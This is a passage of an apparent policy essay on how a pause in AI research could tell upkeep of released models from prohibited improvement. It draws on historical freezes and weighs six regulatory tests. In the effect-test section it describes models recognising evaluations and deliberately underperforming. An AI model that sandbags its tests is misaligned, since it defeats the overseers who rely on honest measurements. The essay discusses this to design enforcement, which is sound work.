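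It would apparently make no difference if A and B had the same owner. The law defines affiliates as companies under common control and adds up their revenue to decide whether a developer is large enough for the heavier duties, but it does not add up their compute. If a pause copied this wording, developers would have an incentive to divide their training between subsidiaries.

Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a customer that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission looks at whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Many developers keep secret how much compute they used. If the customer can neither find out nor estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of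 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that the law treats as a systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat large and small models differently. It expects customers to become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*. Composer 2 would be one such case, because on Robinson's figures Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the threshold. Cursor's duties would still cover only its own modification. The insurer would be far below the threshold.

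The rule would be too loose for a pause. The reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably added less than 20% to the model's compute, so a customer could match that large gain in capability and stay below the one-third threshold. The threshold also rises with the original model's training compute, and for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP it would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than 300 times MIRI's ceiling. The Commission was deciding who should write documentation and assess risks, so it had no reason to limit capability gains.

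The guidelines are more useful on affiliates, because the one-third rule applies only to companies that are separate from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, points out that when the provider or someone working for it fine-tunes the model later, the result always counts as the same model. A subsidiary posing as a customer would then count as the developer. The Commission decides case by case who has made a modification. One important factor is who controls the weights, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's interface.

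That factor would cause trouble if all of a developer's training were counted together under a pause. The provider of a closed model controls the weights of every version its customers make, so all of their jobs might count towards its total. At 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, about 5,600 small jobs would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²³, although none of them built on another. A fairer method would keep a separate total for each model, adding the original run to every later run that led to that model, whoever carried it out. Each of the five thousand insurers would then have its own small total, and the two companies in the California example would share a large one. Officials would still need another rule for the requests and graders that customers send back, because these can improve a developer's next model without any transfer of weights.

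## How maintenance exemptions worked in earlier freezes

Governments tried to separate upkeep from improvement long before anyone proposed pausing AI research. American law has let companies repair old power stations without fitting new pollution controls. A nuclear arms treaty let two superpowers modernise existing missiles but develop few new ones. The United States has also maintained nuclear warheads without exploding any, allowed patches for Huawei equipment during a trade ban, and exempted some virus experiments from a funding pause. These exemptions mostly kept existing things working, as intended, but most also allowed some of the improvement that the freeze was supposed to prevent.

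### Repairs to old power stations

The US Clean Air Act requires companies to fit modern pollution controls when they build a power station or factory. Congress exempted existing plants until their owners modified them. The law defines a modification as "any physical change", or change in operation, that increases the plant's pollution, according to *State of New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington.

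Read literally, the Clean Air Act's definition of a modification could cover a new pump. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has therefore excluded routine maintenance, repair and replacement since the 1970s. It decided each case by weighing the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. Because the exclusion had no end date and a scrubber, which removes sulphur from a plant's smoke, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, owners had good reason to repair an old plant for as long as they could.

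Some of the repairs were very large. In the 1980s Wisconsin Electric planned to rebuild much of its Port Washington plant, whose oldest unit dated from 1935, so that it could run for about twenty more years. EPA decided that this was not routine maintenance, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1990. In November 1999 the government sued seven utility companies over similar work. One case concerned eleven projects at the Sammis plant in Ohio, costing about $136 million. A judge ruled in 2003 that they were not routine, and the owner later agreed to spend about $1.1 billion, mostly on pollution controls. American Electric Power settled its case in 2007 by agreeing to spend $4.6 billion on controls.

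Duke Energy's case was about how to measure an increase in pollution. Duke had replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes so that its ageing units could run longer each day. Suppose a plant emits 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide an hour and breakdowns limit it to 6,000 hours a year. If new tubes let it run 7,500 hours, its hourly emissions stay the same, but its yearly emissions rise from 60,000 to 75,000 tonnes. Duke wanted to compare hourly emissions, as a related EPA programme did. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA did not have to measure increases the same way under both programmes. Duke settled in 2015, fifteen years after the government sued.

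The coding agent's formatting repair raises the same difficulty, because how much it improves the agent depends on whether a regulator measures single commands or long jobs.

While these suits were under way, EPA tried to replace its case-by-case judgements with a fixed test. Under a rule it published in October 2003, an owner could replace any component with an identical or equivalent one without a review if the replacement cost no more than 20% of the price of replacing the whole production unit, left the unit's basic design alone, and kept it within its existing emission limits. The owner of a unit worth $500 million could have installed $100 million of new parts this way, and perhaps done so again a few years later. Pollution could also rise, because a plant running below its legal limit had room to emit more.

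New York, fourteen other states, the District of Columbia and several environmental groups challenged the rule. Doctors' associations supported them, as did Calpine, a power company whose many newer gas plants competed with the old ones. Eleven states and much of the power industry sided with EPA, which argued that easier replacement would make plants more efficient and could lower pollution overall.

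The court suspended the rule in December 2003, before it took effect, and struck it down in March 2006. The judges held that Congress had covered "any physical change" that increased pollution. EPA could overlook trifling increases, but it could not excuse large ones on the grounds that the repair was cheap. The Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported EPA, warned in *Court Strikes Down EPA's New Source Review Regulation* (2006) that plants might have to install expensive equipment or close. In 2007, the Supreme Court declined the government's request to review the decision.

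The older maintenance exclusion, with its case-by-case judgements, survived, so by 2010 the concession to existing plants had lasted more than thirty years. According to Congress's auditors, units that had started up in or before 1978 produced 45% of the country's fossil-fuel electricity in 2010 but 75% of the resulting sulphur dioxide. The exclusion only partly explains this, since many of these plants would have kept running anyway.

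The 20% line resembles the MIRI draft's 10²² FLOP threshold for retraining old models. Both measure the resources spent on a change, although the law is supposed to limit the change's effects. Resources are easier to check, but the judges rejected the 20% line because it didn't measure effects.

### A new missile or an old one

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited the number of long-range nuclear weapons and was meant to slow their improvement. Each side could modernise and replace its missiles, but could test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental missile.

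The treaty therefore had to define what counted as a new type of missile. According to the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, which reproduces the treaty and its agreed interpretations, a missile was new if it had a different number of stages or a different kind of fuel from any missile tested by 1 May 1979. It was also new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Throw-weight is the weight of the warheads and of the equipment that aims and protects them.

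American negotiators first wanted to ban almost all modifications, including better guidance, but gave up because the Pentagon, like the Soviet military, was planning improvements. They settled on 5% because aerial photographs and remote monitoring could hardly detect a smaller change, as the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, explained in March 1984. It quoted a senior official who expected the Soviets to make "endless, elegant modifications" within these limits. Accuracy was not on the list, so both sides could keep improving it.

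The definition compared every version with the missiles of May 1979, which kept small changes from adding up to more than 5%, provided that both sides knew what those missiles had been like. If each version had only needed to stay within 5% of the one before, ten successive increases of 4% would have produced a missile 48% larger.

In October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a ten-warhead missile, the SS-24, and declared it its one new type. In February 1983 it tested another, which the Americans called the SS-25. Soviet officials described it as a modernised SS-13, a missile they had first tested in 1965 and had deployed only about sixty of. Like the SS-13, it had three stages and used solid fuel. American officials thought its throw-weight was much greater, but they had incomplete data on the SS-13, which dated from a time of poorer surveillance. Soviet officials replied that the Americans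 had the wrong figure for the SS-13's throw-weight.

The Soviet Union also sent much of the data from its test flights in code. The treaty banned coding only where it would impede verification. *Salt Shakers*, an article in the CIA's files, attributes this wording to both sides' wish to keep the right to use codes. A more specific rule would also have revealed what American intelligence could intercept.

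In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists concluded that the United States could not prove a violation, though it suspected that the Soviet side had planned to use the loophole from the start. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) judged, after two years of tests, that the SS-25 was a prohibited second new type. It added that the missile would break the treaty even if the Soviet account were true, because a single warhead on an old type had to make up at least half of the throw-weight, and American analysts believed that the SS-25's was lighter. The Soviet government called the charges imaginary. In a June 1985 statement, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, it insisted that it was only modernising the SS-13 as the treaty allowed. A Soviet diplomat also pointed out that Washington was planning a second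 new missile of its own, the Midgetman, according to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*.

Later figures support the American view. In 1991, for the next arms treaty, START, the Soviet Union declared a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25. START measured throw-weight in its own way, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of two-thirds when the limit was 5%.

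The dispute outlasted SALT II, which the United States had never ratified, though both governments had said they would observe it. On 27 May 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States would stop doing so, and gave Soviet violations as the main reason in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. That November the United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits by deploying another bomber with cruise missiles. By then the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-25. START banned most encryption of test data and required both sides to declare the characteristics of their existing missiles, so later disputes would at least start from agreed figures.

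### Warheads without explosions

The United States conducted its last explosive nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium, which President Clinton extended. The weapons laboratories could still maintain the warheads in any way that did not involve a nuclear explosion. Each year they take some warheads apart and look for signs of ageing, run computer simulations, and carry out experiments with plutonium that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The laboratory directors then report whether they need to resume explosive tests.

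When a warhead gets too old, the US government rebuilds it in a life extension programme, replacing worn parts and sometimes adding modern ones. In 2010 the Obama administration promised that these programmes would "not support new military missions or provide for new military capabilities".

The B61-12 tested that promise. It is a rebuilt version of the B61, a bomb the United States has had since the 1960s. It was to replace four older versions, and it uses the nuclear components of one of them, with a yield of up to 50 kilotons. The government also gave it a guided tail because the older versions were unguided.

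The analyst Hans Kristensen estimated that half of the guided bombs would land within about 30 metres of the target, compared with about 110 metres for unguided ones. A rule of thumb for attacks on hardened targets, such as bunkers, shows why this matters:

lethality ∝ yield^(2/3) ÷ (miss distance)²

Reducing the miss distance from 110 to 30 metres makes the bomb about 13 times as lethal. An unguided bomb would need almost fifty times the yield to match that. The whole gain came from the tail, as the nuclear components did not change.

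Officials replied that the B61-12 added no capability to the arsenal as a whole. One of the bombs it replaced had a yield of up to 360 kilotons, and greater accuracy let a smaller explosion do the same job with less fallout. Critics objected to this combination of accuracy and lower yield. James Cartwright, a retired general who had been vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2015 that it might make the bomb seem more usable to a president. Both sides agreed about what the tail did but disagreed about whether to compare the new bomb with the version whose nuclear parts it reused or with all the bombs it replaced.

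The government finished the first B61-12 in November 2021 and the last in December 2024. The Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not repeat the 2010 promise, and the government has since started work on the W93, which it describes as a new warhead. The ban on explosions held far longer than the promise about capabilities. Foreign governments can detect an underground explosion with seismometers, but the administration decided for itself what counted as a "new military capability".

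During a research pause, a promise not to change a model's weights would still allow gains from scaffolding, like the one Kimi K2.5 got from different software. In the same way, a promise to reuse old nuclear parts allowed a guided tail that made a bomb much more accurate.

### Patches for Huawei's customers

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, without a licence. Many people already depended on Huawei equipment, including customers of small telephone companies in rural America. Four days after the ban began, the department issued a temporary general licence, which any company could use without applying.

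The licence allowed American companies to help keep existing Huawei networks running if the operator had signed its contract by 16 May 2019, the day of the ban. They could also support phones that Huawei had put on sale by that date. Both kinds of support could include software updates and patches. Companies could also share information with Huawei about security flaws and, at first, work with it on 5G standards.

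The department issued the licence for 90 days but renewed it five times, so it lasted almost fifteen months. Operators in rural areas asked for more time to replace their equipment. Huawei complained of unfair treatment and said the renewals made little difference to its business. A bipartisan group of senators objected to the separate licences the department was granting for new sales to Huawei. The general licence expired on 13 August 2020, after which the department kept a much narrower permission for security research on existing networks.

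The cut-off date was effective. Google continued to update older Huawei phones, but the Mate 30, which Huawei launched in September 2019, came without Google's apps, so it was much harder to sell outside China. Huawei still used the exemption to sell an old phone as new. In 2020 it sold a "New Edition" of the P30 Pro in a new colour, with Google's apps installed. The law treated this as an old product because the P30 Pro predated the ban.

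The New Edition did little to undermine the ban because it was essentially a phone from early 2019. A list of permitted product names and dates kept Google's apps off Huawei's Mate 30, but a similar list for released AI models would have allowed DeepSeek's large upgrade of R1, which the company called "minor".

The larger gap in the restrictions on Huawei was outside the maintenance licence, and it was harder to limit than support for old phones. Until the rules tightened in 2020, American companies could sell Huawei many chips made abroad, and manufacturers could use American equipment to make chips that Huawei had designed.

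### Exemptions from the virus funding pause

On 17 October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals, or more contagious through the air. It also asked researchers to stop work already under way. The pause did not cover routine testing of natural viruses unless researchers expected it to have such an effect. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

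The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the work, initially identified 18 affected projects and had exempted seven of them from the pause by December. By the end of the pause, it had exempted ten of 21 affected projects, five on influenza and five on MERS.

The MERS projects show why the agency was willing to grant exemptions. Researchers needed an animal in which to test vaccines and treatments, but ordinary mice do not catch MERS. One option is to adapt the virus to mice, which makes it more dangerous to a mammal. The pause covered such work even though its aim was medical. Virologists complained that officials had defined the covered research too broadly. Other scientists, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, had called for limits because they thought a laboratory accident with an enhanced flu virus could start a pandemic.

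Other projects continued because NIH decided that the pause did not apply to them. In 2016 it let the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance keep funding work in Wuhan that combined parts of bat coronaviruses, because it did not expect the new viruses to be more dangerous. It required the researchers to stop and tell NIH if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH wrote that mice infected with one of the combined viruses had become sicker than expected and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth denied that it had been late. A condition based on a measured result is better than one based on intentions, but NIH relied on the researchers to report the measurement.

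The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the government replaced it with a review of individual projects before funding. The pause had applied only to government funding, so privately funded research could continue. Because companies pay for most AI research themselves, a regulator could not stop it by withholding grants.

### Where the limits held

The clearest limits in these five cases applied to things outsiders could observe. Foreign seismometers would have picked up an American nuclear test, and anyone could buy a Mate 30 and see that it lacked Google's apps. Limits that depended on someone describing a change as "routine", "modernised" or "no new capability" worked much worse.

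Several limits also failed because they did not cover something important. SALT II limited a missile's size and weight but not its accuracy. The 2003 rule judged a repair by its price and would have ignored added pollution below the legal limit. The promise about warheads covered only the nuclear design, so the weapon was improved by changing its tail. An AI pause that limited only the FLOP used for retraining would have the same weakness.

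It also mattered who decided on exemptions. Power station owners made the first judgement about their own repairs, and the government often challenged them many years later. NIH decided on exemptions for research it had chosen to fund. SALT II had a joint commission where the two sides could argue about the SS-25, but neither could overrule the other. The executive council in the MIRI draft would have the same problem because of its two vetoes.

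An expiry date limited an exemption even when officials kept postponing it. The Huawei licence lasted five times as long as officials first planned, but it did end. The exclusion for power stations had no expiry date, and owners could spend decades extending the lives of plants under it.

### How fast and how visible the exempted work was

In all five cases officials had more time than an AI regulator would have, and usually more to look at.

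| Case | What outsiders could see | Pace of the exempted work |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations | Building work, company accounts, emissions | Large repairs, often years apart |
| SALT II | Missile flights, though much of the data was in code | A handful of tests in the first year |
| Warheads | Budgets and hearings, but not the secret designs | More than ten years for the B61-12 |
| Huawei | Products on sale, but not the contents of every patch | Patches as often as monthly |
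| Virus research | Grant applications and published papers | Experiments lasting months or years |
| Released AI models | Behaviour of the public product, but not internal versions | New versions as often as every five hours |

In the power station suits, the government took years to decide which boiler replacements broke the law, even though replacing a boiler is a large, visible project that leaves invoices. Retraining an AI model would be harder to police, because a developer can do it in a few hours on chips that look the same from outside whatever they are doing. The developer might replace the model hundreds of times before a court ruled.

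The United States could track each flight of the SS-25, but American officials needed two years of tests before they were willing to call it a new type without qualification. At Cursor's fastest pace, a company would release about 3,500 versions of a model in that time. An AI regulator would have one advantage, because inspectors could still test the old model, while American officials in 1983 could not go back and measure the SS-13.

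The ban on nuclear test explosions slowed the improvement of warheads. Designers hesitate to change much in a weapon they cannot test, so they stay close to designs that worked before 1992. AI developers do not have this reason for caution, because they can test a changed model the same afternoon and discard it if it does badly. A pause could not slow AI improvement in the same way by banning tests, because developers and inspectors need them to find out whether a repair is safe.

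Huawei's patches are the closest to AI updates in speed, and the Commerce Department did not try to review them one at a time. It could safely skip those reviews because a phone's hardware limits what a patch can do, so a patch cannot turn a 2019 phone into a 2021 one. A patch to a released model's weights has no such limit.

NIH had 21 virus research projects to consider and could read a written plan for each before deciding. A large AI developer may run thousands of experiments in a week, many of them designed by AI systems, so a review of individual projects would have to be largely automatic. Virus research is more like AI than the other cases are, because a virus experiment can also produce knowledge that speeds up later experiments. A repaired coding agent can start work on its successor the same day, whereas a repaired boiler does not help engineers design the next one. An AI exemption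 that lets through a little prohibited research in the first month could therefore let through more in the second.

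## Rules for telling upkeep from research

An official enforcing a research pause would have to decide, often within hours, whether a particular change to a released model was upkeep. Six kinds of test could settle the question. Each has a counterpart in existing law or in a pause proposal:

- A purpose test allows work that a company does to keep an existing service useful to its users.
- An activity test allows some kinds of work, such as debugging, and restricts others, such as designing algorithms.
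- A method test allows work that uses only techniques on an approved list.
- A size test allows changes that take less than a set amount of computing.
- An effect test allows changes that leave the model unable to do more than before.
- A likeness test allows changes that keep the system as it was on a fixed date.

### Why a company does the work

A test based on the purpose of the work comes closest to the ordinary meaning of research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which governments use to count spending on research and development (R&D) consistently, uses this kind of test in several places. A routine autopsy to find out why someone died is medical care, but a special study of deaths to establish the side effects of a cancer treatment is research. A pilot plant counts as R&D while its main purpose is to gather data, even if the company sells what the plant makes. It stops counting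 once it runs as a normal commercial unit, whatever the company calls it.

An engineer at an AI company who measures how often a released model misuses its tools may be doing it to repair that model or to plan the training of the next one. The measurement is the same in both cases, and only a rule based on purpose is meant to distinguish them.

Officials don't know a company's reasons for changing a model. Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no restricted research is under way. These would cost little, though Scher expects them to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Paying whistleblowers may work better. The US securities regulator gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers can expose a company that lies about its purpose, but there is no lie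 to expose when an honest repair also makes a model much more capable.

### What kind of work it is

Under the Frascati Manual, work counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, planned and budgeted, and likely to produce results that others could reproduce. For software, the manual excludes routine maintenance, debugging, customising a product for one user, and adding functions to an existing program, but includes creating more efficient algorithms based on new techniques. If a fault in a finished product turns out to need further research, that research also counts as R&D.

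The OECD's draft guidance on applying these criteria to software, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), also covers machine learning. Its strongest presumption against counting work as R&D applies to monitoring and maintenance, except when a developer has to redo the whole model-building cycle.

These definitions suit national statistics, where an approximate total is good enough, but would work badly in a pause. The manual compares new work with what the industry already knows, so copying a competitor's method isn't R&D. A developer that retrained a released model with methods its competitors already used would count as doing routine work, however much the model improved.

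The Frascati Manual also describes human input as inherent to creativity and requires every R&D project to have a researcher. The OECD's draft guidance warns that automation could make the steps of a machine-learning project routine, which would call into question whether they count as R&D. A law that borrowed the Frascati definition unchanged might therefore exempt AI-driven research on the grounds that no person had done anything creative.

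A 2023 notice from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), reprinted by Tax Notes, defines a software upgrade as a change that lets the software perform new tasks or materially increases its speed or efficiency. It classifies finding and fixing programming errors in finished software as maintenance. Making a serving program much faster would therefore count as an upgrade under the notice even if engineers used well-known techniques, while the Frascati Manual would treat that work as routine.

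A 2017 US law made companies spread the cost of developing software over at least five years for tax purposes, while they could still deduct maintenance at once. A company that spent $100 million in a year could deduct all of it that year as maintenance, but only $10 million as development. This gave companies an incentive to describe development as maintenance, as a pause would. That incentive has since disappeared for US work because, according to PwC, companies can again deduct development costs at once for tax years beginning after 2024.

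TEI (2024), an association of corporate tax staff, complained that the notice's definition of an upgrade "lacks clarity" and that the notice defined maintenance only as whatever did not qualify as an upgrade. It asked the government for examples and for an objective measure of a material increase. It also proposed letting a company treat a whole project as maintenance if research made up no more than 10% of the cost. This would simplify accounting, but in a pause it would let a developer put $100 million of research into a $1 billion maintenance project.

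Some companies doubt that they could separate upkeep from research. The OECD quotes Amazon telling the US securities regulator that it researches, develops and maintains its products at the same time, and that any dividing line between the costs would be "imprecise".

### Approved methods and pre-agreed plans

Under a method test, officials would compare a developer's training code with a list of approved techniques, like the whitelist in the MIRI draft, so they would not have to judge motives or results. According to Scher, the check would also make secret research less useful. Someone who invented a better training method on a few hidden chips could not use it on a large monitored cluster without inspectors seeing an unfamiliar method.

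Under a fixed list of approved techniques, developers could still make large gains by applying those techniques with more data and computing. Extra computing accounted for much of the improvement in DeepSeek's update of R1. The list would also delay new methods that make models safer until officials added them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more flexible version of the method test for medical devices that contain AI, such as programs that look for signs of a stroke in brain scans. Manufacturers normally need a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software they want to retrain regularly. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the device itself.

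Under FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. The methods section covers the data, the retraining procedure, the performance tests and how updates reach users. The manufacturer can then make those changes without asking the FDA again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

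Before a pause or early in it, a developer could agree on a similar plan for training a model to refuse new kinds of dangerous request. The plan would specify the source of the examples, the training method, the maximum computing for each update, and the tests each new version must pass. When users found a new way around the refusals, the developer could then retrain the model the same day. Manufacturers often use the FDA's plans to make devices more accurate, so a plan for a pause would need to add a limit on improvement to the minimum standard.

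### How much computing a change takes

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, and inspectors can check the estimate against the chips' records afterwards. Neither step requires predicting what the model will be able to do.

The amount of computing a developer uses doesn't measure how much a model improves. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it instead of starting a larger one from scratch, saves 20–76% of the computing. At 76%, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for a new model, would produce a model that otherwise needed about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Improvements to scaffolding or serving software usually involve no training computing that a size test could count.

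In 2024, California's legislature had to choose whether its AI safety bill, SB 1047, would cover models based on their size or their effect. An early version covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final version used computing power and cost instead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that the main question was whether to regulate by those measures or by a system's actual risks.

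### Whether the model can do more afterwards

An effect test directly addresses what a pause is meant to prevent. It does not matter what the developer called the change, why the developer made it or how much it spent.

The best-known rule of this kind in the United States covers changes to nuclear power plants. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.59, an operator can change its plant without prior approval if the change does not require new technical specifications and stays within eight other limits. The operator compares the change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it should withstand. It needs prior approval if the change would more than minimally increase the frequency or severity of one of those accidents, could cause a new type of accident, or would depart from the report's methods of calculation.

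The operator does this evaluation itself, keeps a written record and sends the Commission a summary at least every two years. Read strictly, the rule required approval for any increase in risk, however small, until a 1999 revision made an allowance for minimal increases.

The San Onofre plant in California shows how an operator's own judgement can go wrong. In 2010 and 2011 its owner, Southern California Edison, installed new steam generators as close replacements for the old ones and handled most of the design changes under section 50.59. Each new generator had 377 more tubes than the old one, among other differences. In January 2012 a tube leaked after less than a year of use, and inspectors found unexpected wear in thousands of others. Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013. A full review might also have missed the fault, but section 50.59 let the company install the generators without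 one.

Nuclear engineers can calculate the effect of a change before they make it, but Scher points out that AI developers often cannot. Officials could therefore apply an effect test to an AI update only after the developer had made it.

The measurements are also noisy. On a set of 500 tasks, chance alone could put the scores of two equally good versions of a model that solves 60% of them six points apart, so the test would often miss a two-point gain. Evaluators would need about 18,000 tasks to narrow that margin to one point. A company releasing a version every five hours would produce about 1,700 a year, and if evaluators tested them all, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 85.

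Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and evaluators have no reliable way to work around this. A model that recognises a test might perform below its ability, either because of its training or because it has worked out what a high score would lead to. Partly for this reason, Scher concludes that measured performance "cannot provide definitive evidence" that a developer has broken the rules.

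A model can't fake a correct answer to a difficult programming problem if a computer checks it, so a large rise in scores is good evidence of a capability gain, provided that the answers did not leak into the training data and the old version was not deliberately underperforming. Unchanged scores are much weaker evidence that nothing has improved, because a model can pretend to be unable to solve a problem. Officials could therefore reasonably use an effect test to stop an update, but should be reluctant to approve one based on unchanged scores alone.

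Developers could also manipulate the comparison. Before the pause, a company might test its old model with the best scaffolding and the longest reasoning it could run, which would raise the baseline and leave room for later gains. Inspectors could prevent this by testing the old and new weights side by side, with the same software and the same amount of computing per answer. To judge new scaffolding, they would keep the weights the same and change the software. They could repeat both comparisons whenever someone devised a better test, because the old weights would still exist.

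A pause aimed at AI-driven research might need a narrower test. Scher suggests that an agreement could require new models to score below some level on tests of AI research skill and could limit code to 5% of their training data. Applied to released models, the same idea could allow an update that makes a model better at reading X-rays but would block one that makes it better at designing training experiments. This would protect many useful updates, but it is harder to prove that a model lacks a skill than that it has one.

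### Whether the system matches its state on a fixed date

A likeness test compares every version with the same original, so small changes cannot add up to a large one. SALT II's definition of a new missile worked this way, and US medical device law has a similar rule. A manufacturer can get a product cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on sale. If the older product has changed under a pre-agreed plan, the manufacturer must compare its own product with the version the FDA originally cleared.

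The FDA takes a similar approach to repairs. Under its 2017 guidance, a manufacturer usually needs no new clearance for a software change that only returns a device to the specification of its most recently cleared version, or that only strengthens its cybersecurity. This works for medical devices because they have written specifications, which general-purpose models lack. Officials would have to judge a model's updates against either its measured performance, which has all the problems of an effect test, or its exact weights, which would rule out every update.

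Under US tax rules, fixing the same kind of software error could count as development one day and maintenance the next. BDO's *IRS Releases Substantive Guidance on the Treatment of Research and Experimental Expenditures* describes the day software is ready for sale, or enters use inside the company, as a pivotal point. Until then, almost all work on the software counts as development, including fixing errors found in testing, but afterward work counts only if it produces a material upgrade.

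A likeness test must also specify what has to stay the same. TEI asked the IRS not to treat software as upgraded when a company changes it only to keep up with technological advances and remain "at status quo". That is sensible for accounting software, but during a pause, a model would have to be compared with the same developer's model as it stood on a fixed date. Comparing it with other products would be dangerous, because every developer could then justify improving its model by pointing to its rivals' improvements.

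### Five changes under six tests

The tests often disagree about the same change. Take these five examples:

- Engineers replace a faulty numerical shortcut in the serving software, as Anthropic did in 2025.
- A new algorithm halves the computing needed for each answer without changing the weights.
- After users discover a new way to misuse a model, its developer spends 10²¹ FLOP training it to refuse.
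- A customer uses reinforcement learning to improve a model at one task, with 50,000 requests and sixteen attempts at each.
- A new agent program, which plans its work and retries failed steps, helps an old model finish longer jobs.

The table assumes that the method list covers only training techniques and that the size limit is 10²² FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft would start to require approval.

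| Test | Numerical bug fix | Serving speed-up | Retraining against misuse | Customer's reinforcement learning | New agent program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Allowed | Allowed if the aim is cheaper service | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the stated aim |
| Activity | Allowed | Restricted, as a new algorithm or an upgrade | Allowed if the method is known | Allowed as customisation | Allowed under Frascati, but an upgrade under the tax notice |
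| Method | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the method is listed | Allowed if the method is listed | Allowed |
| Size | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on whether practice attempts count | Allowed |
| Effect | Allowed if compared with the model before the fault | Allowed, since answers do not improve | Allowed if scores on harmless tasks stay the same | Restricted if the tests cover the customer's task | Restricted |
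| Likeness | Allowed if compared with the model before the fault | Allowed if answers stay the same | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |

The bug fix passes every test unless officials take the faulty model as the baseline.

The agent program passes the method and size tests because the developer does no training. Those tests are the easiest to apply, and the MIRI draft relies largely on them. The program would fail an effect test, and it would fail a likeness test that covered the surrounding software, but it would pass a likeness test that covered only the weights.

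A likeness test probably gives the wrong result for the misuse retraining. It would block the change because the weights no longer match the original, even though the change makes the model safer and barely affects anything else. An effect test handles this case better.

The customer's fine-tuning run probably makes the model much better at one narrow task. A strict effect test would therefore prohibit it even if the task had no bearing on AI research, while a test limited to research skills would prohibit it only if the task were machine-learning work.

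The six tests work worst on the serving speed-up. The model gives the same answers, so the effect and likeness tests detect no change, even though the AI systems that do the developer's research would also run faster. The activity test would block the speed-up, but it would also deny the saving to ordinary customers. A limit on the output of the developer's own research teams would work better than any of the tests.

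### Combining the tests

The size and method tests can be used before a developer makes a change, but the effect test usually works only afterwards. A practical system would therefore use the first two to grant permission and the effect test to check whether the permission had been a mistake.

The rules would start with a change log. For every change to a model's weights, serving software, scaffolding or filters, the developer would record the reason, the person or AI system responsible, the computing power used, and the test scores before and after. Scher describes a cryptographically signed ledger of code that inspectors could audit later and a company could not secretly rewrite. Inspectors could also compare the log with the products that customers received. The log would have to reach inspectors every day, because a summary every two years, as nuclear operators provide, would be far too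 slow for AI.

Companies could register larger projects in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Scher expects automated review to be much quicker than committee review of medical research, though the later effects of a project are hard to predict. Registration would also make prohibited work harder to excuse, because either the reviewers had wrongly approved it or the company had avoided registering it, which would itself be a serious violation.

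Small changes could receive automatic permission. Developers could apply software patches, filter updates and rollbacks as soon as they logged them. They could retrain a model if they used a listed method, followed a pre-agreed plan and stayed within a limit on total computing. That limit would have to cover all retraining of the model since the pause began, including practice attempts.

Small gains from permitted updates can compound into a large one. If each update improved a model as much as 1% more training computing would, no test could detect the gain from a single update. But after 250 updates, the model would perform as if its developer had trained it with twelve times as much computing. At 0.1% per update, the total gain would be only 28%. Inspectors could not tell these two rates apart from a single update, but they could easily do so by comparing the latest version with the original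 every few months.

Random audits would help catch companies that deliberately label research as maintenance. If inspectors closely examined 2% of all logged changes, a single disguised change would have a 98% chance of escaping examination, but if a company disguised 100 changes, inspectors would have about an 87% chance of examining at least one. Audits would therefore probably catch repeated mislabelling but miss a single large violation, which an effect test is more likely to reveal.

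Somebody independent of the developer would have to run this system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear plant since 1978, and Scher proposes similar auditors for AI companies. These auditors would have to understand the code well enough to challenge a label, and many people with that expertise work for the companies they would inspect.

### Emergency patches and expiry dates

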